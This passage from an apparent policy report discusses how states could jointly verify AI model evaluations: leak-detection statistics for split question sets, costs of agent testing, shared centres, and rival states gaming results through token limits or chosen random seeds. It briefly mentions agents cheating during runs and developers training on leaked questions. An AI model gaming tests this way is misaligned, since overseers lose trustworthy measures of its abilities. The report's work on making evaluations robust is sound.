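**Fresh questions written to a shared specification** make memorised answers useless. States might agree on the subject, format and difficulty, and each write its own questions. A developer can still train a model on thousands of similar questions, which improves its score more than its general ability. If two states get matching results, that is stronger evidence than a rerun of the same questions, but differing results are harder to interpret because one set of questions may be more difficult.

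### A thousand questions for ten states

Giving each state a different secret set limits the damage from any one leak. Suppose an international centre writes 1,000 questions and gives each of ten states 100 of them, chosen at random. The centre tests a model on all 1,000 and reports a score of 30 per cent. Each state then tests the model on its own share. As before, the table assumes a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap.

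| What the states want to know | What they compare | Smallest gap they can reliably detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the reported score right? | One state's 100 questions, run once, with the reported 30 per cent | About 13 points |
| The same, if all ten states pool their results | All 1,000 questions, run once, with the reported 30 per cent | About 4 points |
| Did the centre report one state's share correctly? | The state's and the centre's results on the same 100 questions, ten runs each | About 4 points |
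| Has a share leaked to the developer? | Each share with the other 900 questions, one run | About 18 points |

A single state can therefore catch only a gross error in the total. It does much better if the centre publishes the results for each share separately, because both sides then use the same questions and differences in difficulty cancel out. (The estimate assumes that the questions are about as unstable as the software tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues studied.)

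The test for leaks has to be stricter, because with ten shares, one will often look odd by chance even if none has leaked. If the developer had trained its model on one share and the model's score on that share rose from 30 to 90 per cent, everyone would notice, although the overall score would rise by only 6 points. A gain of 11 points on one share, about the largest that Singh measured, would usually go undetected.

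An inflated share also shows which state's copy leaked. It doesn't prove that the state gave the questions away, because the developer could have recorded them when the state ran its test.

A hundred questions are too few to study rare behaviour. If a model gives dangerous help on 1 per cent of questions, a state with 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer. The centre could give each question to two states so that they could check each other, but this would double the number of places from which a question could leak.

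### What does one serious test cost?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work of testing one model. METR runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. These should take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need fixing, and several people review suspicious runs to see whether the agent cheated.

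The computing cost depends mainly on the tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of their tests at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified with a leading model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for harder tests. The Decoder reports a METR experiment in which agents could spend up to $10,000 speeding up the training of a small language model.

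The last column shows what 200 tasks with ten attempts each would cost at those rates.

| Kind of task | Cost per attempt | 2,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of Kapoor and Stroebl's runs | $1.84 | $3,700 |
| Fixing software, most expensive agent | $32 | $64,000 |
| Reproducing a research paper | $475 | $950,000 |
| Speeding up model training, at METR's limit | $10,000 | $20 million |

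A state would run only a handful of tasks of the last kind, rather than 2,000, and accept a much less certain result.

Limiting tokens to save money can make a test understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of the tasks leading models could complete from about 2 hours to 14. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, 2,000 attempts that each used all their tokens would cost $5,000 at the lower limit and $100,000 at the higher one. Prices per token are falling, but AISI expects a week-long task to need billions of tokens.

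By using fewer tasks, researchers can cut the computing needed for ordinary question-and-answer tests 100-fold or more and still rank models correctly, but the best reduction for agent tests is about 2- to 3.5-fold. Even a correct ranking may not be enough for an agreement whose rules depend on the score itself.

Staff would probably cost more than computing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts basic pay for senior technical staff at $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office. Five people at UK rates would cost $630,000 to $875,000 a year before overheads. New tasks are also expensive. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, says that paying people to attempt the main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand, and that creating the tasks cost even more.

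A state that tested four models a year on software and hacking, and wrote some of its own tasks, might therefore spend $1 million to $2 million a year. Many middle-income governments could afford that. But if all 187 signatories of the test ban did it separately, together they would spend more than the CTBTO's whole budget, even at the lower figure.

Money is not the only obstacle. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans for computing power were still unclear in March 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three joint exercises, though Canada could surely pay to do so. A state can still re-score logs cheaply. At $1 per million tokens, having a judge model read all 2.5 billion tokens of Kapoor and Stroebl's logs would cost about $2,500,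 compared with $40,000 to produce them.

### Sharing a centre

Ten states could share a $2 million centre for $200,000 each, much as the Benelux countries share their waveform work. But they would get only one independent check from it, so a mistake at the centre would mislead all of them.

They would also have to agree on who controls it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Even Kenya's fraud tasks depended on Singapore's scoring method. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the models' mistakes had little control over the models. The records don't show whether that division of work caused the errors.

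Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model, lead part of the work and have clear rights to publish. A pooled centre could guarantee each member some computing time and let it choose its own tests. Free credits from a developer are a poor substitute. Of the 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, only two had a high degree of independence, and those two controlled both their test design and their computing resources. One of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on a graphics chip for its main study.

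### Would more testers mean more rival claims?

Governments that disagree about June 2020 at least have the same recording from Makanchi. In AI testing, each state would produce its own data and could publish whichever run suited it. Results can differ by a few points through chance alone, and by far more if the settings differ. A government that wanted to restrict a rival's model could report that the model completes 14-hour hacking tasks, and the developer's government could lower the token limit and report only 2-hour tasks. Both would have run the test honestly, and a state without specialists might conclude that AI tests can be made to show anything. This is a serious argument for letting only a few trusted bodies run the tests.

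The usual reply is that open logs would expose the trick, since anyone with both logs could see in minutes that the token limits differ. Open logs also reveal mistakes. When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team analysed its own logs, it found that test data had leaked into one of its agent programs, and it removed that program in December 2025.

But logs can't reveal a run that has been left out of them. States could register each run and its settings before starting it, and disregard unregistered runs. A state that holds an open model could still try different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) in private until one gave the score it wanted. To prevent this, the rules could require the seed to come from the public beacon after registration. For a closed model, the developer's record of requests would show how many times the state had run the test, though the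 developer would have its own interest in the result.

Publishing the logs also reveals the test questions. A tester can publish them after it retires the questions, but a dispute may need to be settled sooner. Until then, cleared analysts from several states, including the accused developer's own, could read the logs under rules like those of *BioDisclose*. For tests about weapons, this arrangement might be permanent, and states without analysts in the group would have to decide which analysts to believe.
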